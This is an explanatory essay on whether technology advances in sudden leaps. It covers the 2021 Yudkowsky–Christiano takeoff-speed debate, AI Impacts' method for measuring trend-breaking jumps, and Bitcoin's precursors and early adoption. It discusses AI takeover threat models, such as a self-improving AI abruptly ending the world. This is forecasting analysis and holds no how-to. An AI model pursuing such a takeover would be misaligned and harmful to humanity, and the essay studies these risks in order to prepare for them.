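# Sudden and gradual progress in technology: Bitcoin, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and other cases, and how to judge whether a jump breaks a trend

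## The dispute and the cases each side uses

People who study technology disagree about whether it mostly improves step by step or sometimes leaps ahead. They usually track progress by plotting a *metric* over time, a number such as the tonnage of the largest ship or the playing strength of the best chess program. The *state of the art* is the best value anyone has reached by a given date, and the *trend* is the line or curve that fits the earlier record values. They can then ask whether a new invention continued the trend or landed well above it.

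Forecasters of artificial intelligence have argued hardest in recent years about how often technologies leap ahead. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that humans do. AGI could arrive with little warning if technologies often leap far beyond what came before, but if such leaps are rare, weaker versions should come first and people should notice them.

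Scott Alexander explained why the dispute matters in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a gradual transition, or "slow takeoff", researchers can test systems slightly below human ability and learn from what goes wrong, governments have time to react, and no single actor controls the outcome. In a "fast takeoff", conventional opinion may still put AGI thirty years away on the day it appears. Safety methods then have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, although whoever holds the first system could use it without persuading anyone. People who expect a gradual transition therefore have reason to work on steering governments and companies, while those who expect a sudden one have reason to get the technical details right early. Forecasters still treat the question as open. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 timelines update*, listed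 takeoff speeds among the things his group keeps monitoring as evidence comes in.

### The exchange of autumn 2021

Most of the historical cases in this dispute come from a series of online conversations between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, also takes that danger seriously but expects it to build up visibly. Yudkowsky had argued a similar question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would transform the world over decades, as the Industrial Revolution did. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave a new argument for gradual progress. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to work out how to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version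 first, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world.

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky posted a running commentary on that essay in a chat channel, and Christiano joined him the same night (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They continued on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). A larger group then spent ten days discussing whether history can settle the dispute (Christiano, Ngo and colleagues). Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion in October and November.

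World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, and Christiano expects a complete four-year period in which it doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth of about 5% a year until an AI abruptly ends the world. The two forecasts look much the same until very late, so they struggled to find anything to bet on, though they eventually made one bet, on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a large part of why past cases became so important to the dispute. In November, Yudkowsky suggested that they should disagree about the past more, since past events are concrete and both men could check them.

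### What each man claims

Yudkowsky's thesis concerns *precursors*, earlier systems that already had most of the parts or ideas of a later one. In the September transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he granted that precursors can nearly always be found in hindsight, but rejected the idea that a precursor containing 95% of the technology must also have had a tenth or more of the effect. He challenged Christiano to name the cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas, came out a year earlier, and carried a tenth as many transactions.

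Yudkowsky argues that technology passes through several stages before it affects the world, and that a threshold at any stage can turn a small improvement into a large effect. His favourite model was the chain reaction in a pile of uranium. If each generation of neutrons yields 0.999 times as many in the next, the reaction dies away, and if it yields 1.001 times as many, it grows. After ten thousand generations, about one neutron in 22,000 remains in the first case, while a single neutron has become about 22,000 in the second. Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems able to improve themselves may cross a similar threshold. Alexander was not sure that the comparison holds, because he could see nothing in AI that corresponds to the loss of neutrons. He thought that any AI that can keep improving itself has already crossed the threshold, and that the open question is how long each improvement takes.

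Read strictly, Yudkowsky's thesis is modest. He said he was only describing possible histories in which a precursor exists without a proportionate effect, and one real example is enough to show that a precursor does not guarantee such an effect. But at the end of the same conversation he claimed that the real world is full of technologies that began as unprecedented prototypes inside big fields, in areas with too little investment to guarantee a close rival. A handful of striking examples cannot establish this broader claim, because one would also have to know how many technologies did not begin this way.

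Christiano told the larger group that "generally it takes a lot of work to do stuff", which he called a strong empirical fact about technology, and that more people generally work on a problem when the returns are bigger, which he called a slightly weaker fact about sociology. In November he said that a giant jump would surprise him in a domain where many people are making slow, steady progress. Together these claims imply that large jumps become rarer as the stakes rise, because many well-funded competitors have already made the easy gains. But a large laboratory that moves into a neglected field, where one programmer used to set the record, can pull several years ahead, and that is how Christiano explains AlphaGo, the Go program built by DeepMind.

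Christiano presented both parts as typically true, not always true. Discussing a new AI method that might have learned Atari games from a quarter of the data previously needed, he said that he might have given a jump like that a 10% chance, and that an opponent earns little credit for citing isolated jumps. To earn more, the opponent would have to have given such jumps a higher chance beforehand without also predicting many that never came. By Alexander's account, Christiano gave a sudden AI transition, or fast takeoff, about a one-in-three chance.

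Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most sharply about whether investment will go to the work that produces transformative AI. Yudkowsky accepts that AI may attract enormous investment, but thinks the decisive system could still come from a strange prototype outside the heavily funded work, as the Wright brothers' machine came from outside the general effort to improve transport. Christiano replied that anything close to transformative AI will lie well inside the crowded part of the field, and agreed that his view depends on this. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, raised a different objection to Yudkowsky's side. If "it is just a fact about physics, so it can't be that unlikely" justifies giving a sudden AGI more than a 5% chance, he could not see how to avoid giving the same chance to countless startups whose plans to revolutionise an industry also look plausible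 from the inside, though most come to little.

Each man also thought the other's view explained too much. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he cited a leap, the field turned out to have been too small or too poorly funded to count. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for AlphaGo after the event but declined to say what would leap next, and that anyone who expects jumps should be marked down for every uneventful year in batteries, solar panels and microscopes. Both complaints look fair. A leap in a neglected field is only weak evidence against Christiano's view, so in any historical case the spending and the number of people at work beforehand matter as much as the size of the jump.

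### The two lists

Alexander listed each side's favourite examples on Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky's are Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, and the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano's are the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, chess engines, inventions such as computers and ships, and world economic output.

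The second list is partly Alexander's own work. He noted that Christiano gave few specifics for individual technologies and pointed to other writers who had collected examples, among them Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano's comparisons were early computers, modern semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing. Both men cite aeroplanes, but Yudkowsky means the first machine that flew, while Christiano means the industry that made flying useful over the following decades. Christiano said that someone had to make the Wright Flyer much better before it mattered, and that this is closely tied to why so few people were trying to build one.

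Christiano put the atomic bomb closer to Yudkowsky's sudden end of the spectrum than almost anything else, though still not as far as what Yudkowsky expects of AI. They disagree about what the smooth growth of world output shows. Yudkowsky agrees that it is one of the smoothest curves there are, but thinks it is smooth because it combines so many separate products and bottlenecks that a jump in one barely shows. If he is right, smooth growth in the whole economy is weak evidence about any single invention.

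Both men also use the comparison of chimpanzees with humans, though it is not about a technology. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world, so a small change in design can produce a vast range of abilities at once. Christiano concedes that the case is awkward for him, but replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking. He argues that a trait can change very fast when nothing has yet been optimising it, whereas AI developers will be optimising for usefulness from the start. Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows what kinds of design are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

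### Three questions that run together

Much of the exchange is hard to follow because "fast", "discontinuous" and "sudden" stand in for one another. They refer to different things.

Speed is how steeply the metric rises, and a continuous rise can still be steep. Christiano's so-called slow takeoff has the world economy doubling in four years, about six times as fast as now. According to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his reply on chimpanzees, that is much faster than any mainstream view. Alexander later made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, comparing such a rise to the face of Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three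 years without a break in the curve.

Whether progress breaks a trend depends on how fast the same metric improved before. If a metric has doubled every year for a decade, another doubling continues the trend, however startling the result. A 30% gain in one year breaks the trend if the metric had been growing by 1% a year, even if the new level is unimpressive.

A technology can affect the world suddenly even when it keeps improving along the same trend. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI whose intelligence triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15 points, researchers publish a minor paper. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The effect can also lag behind the technology. Yudkowsky expects regulators to hold up self-driving cars long after the technology works, in which case economic statistics would show little of a large technical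 advance.

A gradualist and a sceptic of gradualism can both be right about one event if one is looking at the engineering and the other at the consequences. But each side can also escape a counterexample by switching measures. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that people can always find, after the fact, a metric, group or range of years that makes progress look like a straight line. Christiano answered a similar objection from Yudkowsky by offering predictions in advance on whatever measure Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs and revenue. That is a good answer for future events, but people can still choose the metric for a past case with hindsight, so the choice needs a defence each time.

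### Why trading analogies does not settle it

A *reference class* is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the usual example of a team designing an academic curriculum. A forecaster can predict how long the team will take from the details of its plan or from how long earlier teams took. The second method works well when there are many earlier cases and they are much alike.

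AGI has no such obvious reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) told Hanson that the method needs cases drawn almost independently from one distribution, and that people tend to pick analogies after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson held that forecasts about the distant future should still rest on reference classes. *Inside Outside View* recounts that Yudkowsky called the resulting exchange of analogies "reference class tennis". In Alexander's example, one side argues that AI progress will be slow because AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other that it will be fast because AI is an evolutionary step like the one from apes to humans. The first side then compares AI to the invention of the computer, and the second to the atomic bomb. By the end, one side is arguing that computers have hard cases, like turtles, and turtles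 are slow. Each of these similarities is real, but trading analogies gives no way to rank them.

Yudkowsky had tried to solve this problem in 2013 with a long paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion. *New report*, the announcement of that paper, proposed that each side write down a curve showing how much further progress a given investment in intelligence yields, so that past observations could contradict one of the curves. Neither man presented such curves in the 2021 conversations.

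The larger group in the transcript by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues made more progress on what can still be learned from history. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, thought the answer was very little. He said that someone in 1800 who learned that a new kind of bomb would level cities should work on the physics, because the historical sizes of boats and buildings are almost no guide to its power. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, preferred to start from a *base rate*, which is how often something happens across a whole class of cases, and then look at the details of the particular case. If one technology in twenty had made such a leap, he would start at 5% and adjust as he learned more. He would adjust a lot for "entirely new physics", but he saw nothing comparable in AI. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the group, added that old cases can be informative even where the domains have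 nothing in common, since they show how rare great insights are and in which direction people tend to misjudge new inventions.

Christiano observed that progress in Go is easy to measure by how many rating points the best program gained each year, and that the hard part may be combining many tasks into one measure that anybody cares about. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but wondered whether ratings far above the human level, calculated among a few top programs, still measure quite the same thing.

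## How to measure whether a jump breaks a trend

The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years earlier the new value arrived than it would have on the past trend. Measuring in years makes it possible to compare jumps in technologies as different as bridges and bombs. The group's researchers had used slightly different methods since 2015, and in 2019 they tried to apply a single procedure to their case studies, described in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

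### The calculation

The researcher begins by choosing a metric and collecting its record values. A single invention can affect many metrics. A new cotton gin, which removes seeds from raw cotton, might change how much cotton one worker cleans in a day, what cleaned cotton costs, how many gins are in use, or how many workers get hurt. AI Impacts' choice of metrics depended heavily on which figures it could find. It entered only values it was confident of, so it listed a record known only to be between 10 and 12 as 10, and dated an advance made sometime between 2010 and 2015 to 2015.

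Next the researcher looks at the records before the event and decides what kind of curve they follow, and since when. The past rate of progress is the average gain per year between the first and last records in that stretch. Dividing the new advance by this rate gives the number of years of ordinary progress it represents. The last step is to subtract the years that actually passed:

years ahead of trend = (new record − last record) ÷ (past gain per year) − (years since last record)

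This is the same as subtracting the date when someone reached the new value from the date when the old trend would have reached it. In AI Impacts' example, a record has been rising by 2 units a year, last stood at 600, and five years later jumps to 800. At the old rate, the 200 extra units would have taken 100 years, but they took only 5, so the new record is 95 years ahead of trend. If the metric has been growing by a steady percentage instead, the formula works the same way on the logarithms of the records, because steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

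An advance well above the trend is a *discontinuity*. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *moderate* if it is 10 to 100 years ahead of trend, *large* if it is at least 100 years ahead, and *substantial* in either case.

Because the formula subtracts the elapsed years, a jump that ends a long period without progress may not count as breaking the trend. If a record doesn't change for a century and someone then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the result is zero. That is reasonable if the question is whether the long-run trend predicted the new value, but it does not mean that people watching the unchanged record should have expected the jump.

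Counting in years also makes the thresholds far easier to reach in a slow field than in a fast one. A record that rises 0.1% a year needs to jump only about 10.5% to be 100 years ahead, while one that doubles every year needs to jump about a thousandfold to be even 10 years ahead. This matters for AI, where metrics often improve quickly. For example, in November 2021 Yudkowsky raised EfficientZero, a method for learning Atari games, against Christiano. Its scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky thought that ratio meant little and wanted to know how much more play the older method would have needed to catch up. Christiano agreed that the amount of play was the natural unit. He guessed in the transcript by Christiano and Yudkowsky that the amount needed had fallen fourfold in one year, twofold in the next, and then perhaps fourfold again with EfficientZero.

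On those guesses, the first two years brought an average of one and a half halvings a year. At that rate, EfficientZero's two halvings would have taken 16 months. They took 12, so EfficientZero was four months ahead of trend. Christiano suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold, but even a sixteenfold gain would have been only 20 months ahead. An AI result can astonish specialists and still be far less than ten years ahead of trend, so for AI it helps to also state a jump as a multiple of a normal year's progress.

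### Which curve to extend

Suppose a record rises from 100 in 1900 to 200 in 1950, and later in 1950 someone reaches 260. A straight line through the first two records gains 2 units a year and reaches 260 in 1980, so the new record is 30 years ahead of trend. An exponential curve through the same two points doubles every 50 years and reaches 260 in about 1969, so on that curve the new record is about 19 years ahead.

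A *superexponential* curve rises faster still, because its percentage growth keeps increasing. The simplest one through these points is the hyperbola 10,000 ÷ (2000 − year), which gives 100 in 1900 and 200 in 1950. It would have reached 260 in 1961, only 11 or 12 years late. The differences grow with the size of the leap, as they would if the new record were 1,000 instead of 260:

| Curve through 100 (1900) and 200 (1950) | Years ahead if the 1950 record is 260 | Years ahead if it is 1,000 |
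|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30 | 400 |
| Exponential | 19 | 116 |
| Hyperbola | 11.5 | 40 |

The hyperbola reaches infinity in the year 2000, so no value reached in 1950, however large, could be more than 50 years ahead of it. Choosing this curve therefore rules out a large discontinuity before anyone looks at the jump. The same thing happens with real data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship far bigger than any before it, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

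To limit this freedom, AI Impacts used a straight line or an exponential unless the records very clearly followed something else, and generally did not search for curves that fitted better. It treated records that did not bend upwards as linear and leaned towards the exponential in doubtful cases. When progress seemed to have sped up for good, it started a new trend only at the third fast point, so it raised the expected pace after two jumps in a row but not after one. It usually declined to judge a record if there were fewer than two earlier ones or if it suspected that some were missing.

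A forecaster can also err by expecting a trend to flatten too soon. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) gives examples. Year after year, official forecasters expected solar power's growth to level off, but it continued at the same rate. Measured against their forecasts, every ordinary year would have looked like a leap. Early in 2026, a Wharton team fitted curves to the evaluation group METR's graph of AI capabilities and forecast that progress would slow, but the next model released exceeded the forecast.

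When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander assumes by default that it will last about as long again as it already has. By that rule, a 50-year-old trend should last about another 50 years, not 400, so "400 years ahead" is best read as a measure of the size of the jump and is a poor guide to when the new value would otherwise have arrived.

Many new records land far from the best-guess curve only because the guess was poor. If the earlier records are sparse or scattered, no single line through them deserves much confidence, so a point well off the line is not very surprising. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and called those that were *robust*. Fewer than a quarter of the substantial discontinuities it found were robust. The test is openly subjective. *Discontinuous progress in history* describes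 the robust cases as those clearly outside plausible extrapolations "according to my judgment", and another researcher might have judged some cases differently. A simple check is to try each curve that the earlier records could reasonably support and see whether the conclusion changes. In the invented example, the leap to 260 is substantial on all three curves, but only barely on the hyperbola, and two earlier records are very little to draw any trend from.

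### The field, the effort and the inputs

The best earlier record may belong to someone other than the new record-holder's obvious rival. Much of the argument about EfficientZero compared it with MuZero, the DeepMind program it built on. Christiano pointed out that MuZero did not hold the record for learning from so little play even when it came out, and that a much smaller academic group held it in late 2020. Comparing EfficientZero with MuZero alone would have overstated the advance. It also matters whether the comparison includes unpublished results. If a laboratory improves a program every week but publishes once, its engineers see gradual progress while everyone else sees a jump. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the published results matter for judging how much warning outsiders had.

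The frequency of the records can change the result in either direction. AI Impacts had book production figures only for every fifty or hundred years between 600 and 1800, and found four large discontinuities in them. With figures so far apart, a change that took decades looks like a single step. Frequent records can hide a jump. If the invented record had gone from 200 in 1950 to 260 in 1953 in one step, it would have been 27 years ahead of the straight line. If it had gone to 220, 240 and 260 in three successive years, each step would have been at most nine years ahead, and none would have counted as substantial. Measuring across the whole burst as well as step by step therefore helps.

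A jump in a metric means less when few people had been trying to improve it. Rohin Shah gives the example of petroleum use, which will jump whenever petroleum displaces an inferior fuel, as will the share of people using almost any better product. People had been working on how to heat their homes and travel long distances, not on raising those numbers for their own sake, and these abilities may have improved only a little at the changeover. AI Impacts makes a similar point about software. A new audio player can spread to every computer at almost no cost while being only slightly better than the player it replaces.

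Christiano said his surprise at a jump would depend on how fast earlier progress had been, how many people had worked on the earlier projects and the new one, and how directly each project had aimed at the metric. Yudkowsky replied that if a jump on an unprofitable benchmark is weak evidence against gradual progress because so few people cared about the benchmark, then smooth progress on unprofitable benchmarks is weak evidence for gradual progress. He is right, and this removes a good deal of evidence from both sides.

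Sometimes the *inputs* to progress, such as money, researchers and computing power, rise at the same moment as the metric. Suppose that every doubling of spending had always added 20 units to the invented record, and that the team that reached 260 spent eight times as much as the team that reached 200. Those three doublings account for all 60 extra units, so the new record is exactly on trend when plotted against spending, though it is 19 or 30 years ahead when plotted against time. The graph against time shows how long people had to prepare, while the graph against spending shows whether anyone found a better method. The graph against spending also suggests that somebody watching the budgets could have seen the jump coming. Christiano explains AlphaGo as a jump of this kind.

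### Metrics that start at zero

The formula fails for a *first-of-its-kind case*, a metric that stood at zero until the invention existed, because the past gain per year is zero and the formula divides by it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world presumably went from zero to one, which was infinitely many years of progress in one step. Every metric that starts at zero must make such a jump once, so AI Impacts leaves these cases out of its default estimate of how often leaps occur and treats them as a separate question.

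Technologies that are the first of their kind cannot simply be ignored, because AGI would be one too. The worry is that a new technology may "start high", meaning that its first version already scores well on something that matters. Some features of inventions do start high. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and no series of tiny flying machines led up to that width. AI Impacts replies that most of the examples people can think of are unimportant, like this one. If the new ability were important, people would already have been pursuing the same end by other means, and some broader metric with a history would jump as well. For example, an AGI with a new trait powerful enough to transform the economy should also suddenly change how well its owners can turn resources into profit.

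This reply replaces an unanswerable question with one that researchers can check by looking for the older metric that the invention served. One weakness, which AI Impacts partly concedes, is that its researchers may not have looked properly at very broad metrics when unusual new technologies arrived. Broad metrics can also respond late. If the first version of a machine needs years of improvement before it is useful, as Christiano said of the Wright Flyer, the broad metric will stay flat for those years, whatever happens later.

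It helps to date a capability separately from its effect on the world, and the type of metric is a clue to which of the two it tracks. AI Impacts sorted its metrics into features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but far from the whole purpose; proxies for performance, such as the cotton that one person can gin in a day; and proxies for overall value, such as the real price of books. Nearly all the substantial discontinuities it found were in features. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about seven thousand years ahead of trend in the energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective.

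### Choosing the metric with hindsight

AI Impacts chose its metrics knowing what had happened, and its choices favoured finding jumps. It started with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, then looked for related data. It excluded some artificial cases, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Katja Grace's street after her household discovered the cheapest grocery store.

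Yudkowsky accuses gradualists of the opposite bias. Even if AI ends the world, he says, somebody could look back and find smooth underlying trends. In a debate on Astral Codex Ten about the GPT series of language models, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts English text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody had been able to use a particular score on that test to predict which abilities would appear at that level. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point to a smooth line and then expect the abilities that matter to develop smoothly as well. Somebody who had seen AI develop several times might know where along the line each ability appears, but we have seen it only once.

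Gwern also objected to trend lines because "progress is made out of stacked sigmoids". A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and flattens as a method reaches its limits. On this view, a long smooth trend may consist of several such curves, each from a different method, and past progress doesn't guarantee that somebody will find the next method in time to continue it. Alexander's later essay uses the example of the airspeed record, which propellers, turbojets and then ramjets each raised before reaching their limits.

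A researcher can extend either the long trend or only the latest S-curve, and the choice can change the result. AI Impacts tried both for land speed records. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it fitted one straight line to the whole history. When it split the history into several lines, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, and early jet-propelled cars produced the first two. Somebody in the 1960s who knew only about the older engines could reasonably have been surprised by the jets, although their speeds were consistent with the long trend.

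Christiano offers to forecast any measure that his opponents name in advance, which largely answers the hindsight objection. If they cannot name one, he doubts that their claim has much content. Nobody can score a forecast of a leap that doesn't specify what will leap, whereas the two men's Olympiad bet had a date and an agreed definition of winning. The offer is a weaker answer to Gwern's point, because the ability that matters may be one that nobody thought to measure until it appeared.

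For a past event, the closest substitute for naming the measure in advance is to use records that people kept, or results they paid for, before the invention arrived. The trend should also use only data available then. Forecasts written at the time are better still, because they show what the trend looked like to people who did not know the outcome.

### A checklist for the cases

1. Choose a metric that people already cared about before the event, and note whether it measures a feature, performance or value.
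2. Find the best earlier records anywhere in the field, and check how far apart they are.
3. Work out the years ahead of trend on a straight line and on an exponential, and use a superexponential curve only if the earlier records clearly support one.
4. See whether the verdict survives a change of curve or of starting date. If it does not, the discontinuity is not robust.
5. Ask how many people were trying to improve this metric, and how much they were spending.
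6. Check whether money, researchers or computing power rose at the same time.
7. If the metric started at zero, find the older and broader metric that the invention served, and measure that.
8. Date the effect on the world separately from the advance in capability.

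## Bitcoin

Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to name an earlier, smaller Bitcoin. Christiano never did, and there does not seem to be one. Whether this makes Bitcoin a leap depends on whether one looks at its ideas, its use or its value. Most of its ideas were years old when it appeared, and hardly anyone used it for its first year and a half. Twelve years after its launch, the bitcoins in existence were worth most of a trillion dollars.

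Bitcoin is a digital currency that no company or government runs. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in November 2008 and released the software in January 2009.

### How it works

The basic difficulty with digital money is that anyone can copy data. If a coin is only a file, its owner can pay two people with the same coin, which is the *double-spending problem*. PayPal and banks solve it with private ledgers. When Alice pays Bob $100, the company takes $100 off her balance and adds it to his, and both of them trust the company to do this correctly. Nakamoto wanted a ledger that anybody could read and help maintain, with nobody in charge of it.

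Bitcoin groups payments into blocks, and the network adds a new block about every ten minutes. Each block contains a *hash* of the block before it. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from some data, and it changes unpredictably if any of the data changes. If someone alters an old payment, the hash of its block no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Anyone who knows the latest hash can therefore check the whole history.

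Hashes reveal tampering within a chain, but they do not show which of two properly built chains is the real one, and a cheat could build a second chain that leaves out a payment. The participants can't vote on it, because on an open network one person can pose as thousands. Bitcoin makes them use computing power instead. To add a block, a computer must find a number that, combined with the block's contents, gives a hash beginning with a long run of zeros. The only method is trial and error. A run of ten binary zeros would take about 1,000 attempts, and each extra zero doubles the work, while checking an answer takes a single attempt. This is called *proof of work*. The people who do it are *miners*, and a miner's chance of finding the next block is proportional to their share of the network's computing power.

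Two miners sometimes find a block at nearly the same moment, and the chain splits into two branches. Under the *longest-chain rule*, miners keep the branch that becomes longest and drop the other. To reverse an old payment, an attacker has to redo the work on the block containing it and on every later block, then overtake all the other miners. This works reliably only with more than half of all the computing power. An attacker with less can still succeed by luck soon after a payment, so sellers are supposed to wait. *A Study on Nine Years of Bitcoin Transactions* (Hou and Chen, 2020) repeats Nakamoto's estimate that an attacker with 10% of the computing power has a 20.5% chance of reversing a payment that is one block deep and a 0.024% chance once it is six blocks deep, which takes about an hour.

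The miner who adds a block receives newly created bitcoins. The reward began at 50 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It gives miners a reason to be honest, because other miners will ignore a block that contains an invalid payment, and its miner earns nothing.

Narayanan and Clark, in *Bitcoin's Academic Pedigree* (ACM Queue, 2017), point out that this arrangement is circular. The currency has value only if the ledger is secure, the ledger is secure only if miners put a lot of computing power into it, and miners do that only if the currency has value. Nakamoto therefore had to persuade the first users to start before any of the three conditions held. This also matters for Yudkowsky's argument, because a design that lacks any one of the three may achieve almost nothing, however many of the other ideas it contains.

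### The parts that already existed

Narayanan and Clark trace nearly all of Bitcoin's technical components to academic work of the 1980s and 1990s. Several people had also tried to make digital money or proposed ways to do it.

| Predecessor | Date | What it offered | What it lacked as independent digital money | Did it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Chaum's blind signatures and his company, DigiCash | 1982; company 1990–1998 | Electronic cash that the bank could not trace | Any way to do without the bank | Yes, until the company closed |
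| Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's timestamp chains | 1991 | Linked records that nobody could alter unnoticed | A currency, and a rule for choosing between rival chains | Yes, as a commercial service for dating documents |
| Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor's puzzles | 1992 | Proof of work, as a deterrent to spam | A currency and a ledger | No, it was a research proposal |
| Adam Back's Hashcash | 1997 | A simpler proof of work that used only hashes | Protection against double spending, and any way to pass a token on | Yes, as anti-spam software |
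| Wei Dai's b-money and Nick Szabo's bit gold | 1998 | Money created by proof of work, with a shared record of who owned it | A secure way to settle disagreements about the record | No |
| Hal Finney's reusable proofs of work | 2004 | Proof-of-work tokens that people could pass on | Independence from a central server | Yes, as a working prototype |

With a blind signature, a bank can certify a coin without seeing its serial number, so it can't later tell who spent it. Chaum's system protected privacy well, but one company had to confirm every signature. Gerard (2017), in *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, a hostile history of cryptocurrency, explains that this was unacceptable to the cypherpunks, activists who hoped to use cryptography to escape government control, because they wanted money without any central authority. Bit gold and b-money were proposals without working implementations.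 Gerard says the same of Hashcash, but Back released it as working software, though not as money, before he wrote a paper about it.

B-money and bit gold come closest to the precursor in Yudkowsky's challenge. In both, servers recorded the creation of money by proof of work and every later transfer. If the servers disagreed, the majority would presumably win, and a cheat could gain a majority by setting up enough fake servers. Other researchers had found most of the solution. John Douceur analysed the fake-identity attack in 2002 and proposed requiring every participant to solve puzzles. A 2005 paper suggested counting computing power instead of participants, as Bitcoin does. But the researchers who studied how unreliable computers can agree had not thought of paying participants to be honest, and currency designers had no sound method of reaching agreement.

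Even proof of work on a network without a central server was in use before Bitcoin. David Rosenthal, a retired Silicon Valley engineer, recalls in *The Gaslit Asset Class* (2025) that his group at Stanford won a prize for such a system five years before Nakamoto's paper. The system protected libraries' copies of online journals from tampering.

People who know the subject disagree about how much Nakamoto added. Rosenthal counts one major innovation, the longest-chain rule. Narayanan and Clark think the advance lies in how the parts fit together, and especially in what the puzzles are for. In earlier schemes the solution to a puzzle was itself the money, whereas in Bitcoin it only protects the ledger. The writer Gwern argues in *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011) that Bitcoin contains no mathematical or cryptographic breakthrough, and that a self-taught programmer could have designed it. Szabo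 and another veteran of the field, Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, strongly disagreed. One of them had been trying on and off for fifteen years to invent such a system, and was not sure a practical one was possible until Bitcoin was running.

This disagreement is a problem for any claim about "95% of the ideas", because ideas have no natural unit. But on all these accounts, the step from b-money to Bitcoin was small compared with what Nakamoto inherited, and b-money carried no transactions. Yudkowsky is therefore right in his narrow claim that a close precursor can exist without having a proportionate effect.

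### Why nobody assembled them sooner

Gwern's essay is mainly about the delay between Bitcoin's last necessary component and Nakamoto's paper. He puts it at eight years or more, but the latest item on his dated list is a hash function from 2001, which makes the delay closer to seven.

Slow computers do not explain why Bitcoin was invented so late. Nakamoto estimated that the chain's block headers grow by only 4.2 megabytes a year. Gwern thinks that a version with shorter hashes and a block every twenty minutes would have run on 1990s computers. He also found no patents that stood in the way, and millions of people were already online.

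His own explanation is that cryptographers found the design ugly. Its security depends on honest participants always using more computing power than any attacker, it came without the formal proofs that cryptographers expect, and its ledger never stops growing. The essay's title comes from a programmers' saying that a crude system that works and spreads often beats an elegant one. When Nakamoto announced Bitcoin on a cryptography mailing list, the early replies were mostly critical. Szabo's recollection also supports this explanation. He wrote that nearly everyone who heard the general idea thought it was very bad, and that apart from Nakamoto he knew of only three people who liked it enough to pursue it: himself, Dai and Finney. Of the three, only Finney wrote working software. Narayanan and Clark add that academics then largely ignored Bitcoin for several years, and that many of them argued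 it could not work, although it was already working.

So about four people were trying to build this kind of money, and a leap in such a neglected field is weak evidence against Christiano. Yudkowsky can answer that the related field of online payments was crowded. Investors backed many online payment companies in the 1990s, and none of them built the design that later became so valuable. That is a fair point, but those companies wanted quick, convenient payments, and a system that makes shopkeepers wait an hour would have suited that purpose poorly.

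### The first users

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so its early growth is unusually easy to trace. *Google matrix of Bitcoin network* (Ermann, Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2017) counts everyone who had sent or received bitcoins up to a given date. Jameson Lopp's *Bitcoin 2021 Annual Review* gives the number of registered users of BitcoinTalk, the main discussion forum.

| End of year | Senders and receivers so far | Registered forum users |
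|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 220 | 19 |
| 2010 | 70,987 | 3,127 |
| 2011 | 1,885,400 | 48,827 |
| 2012 | 4,672,122 | 76,680 |

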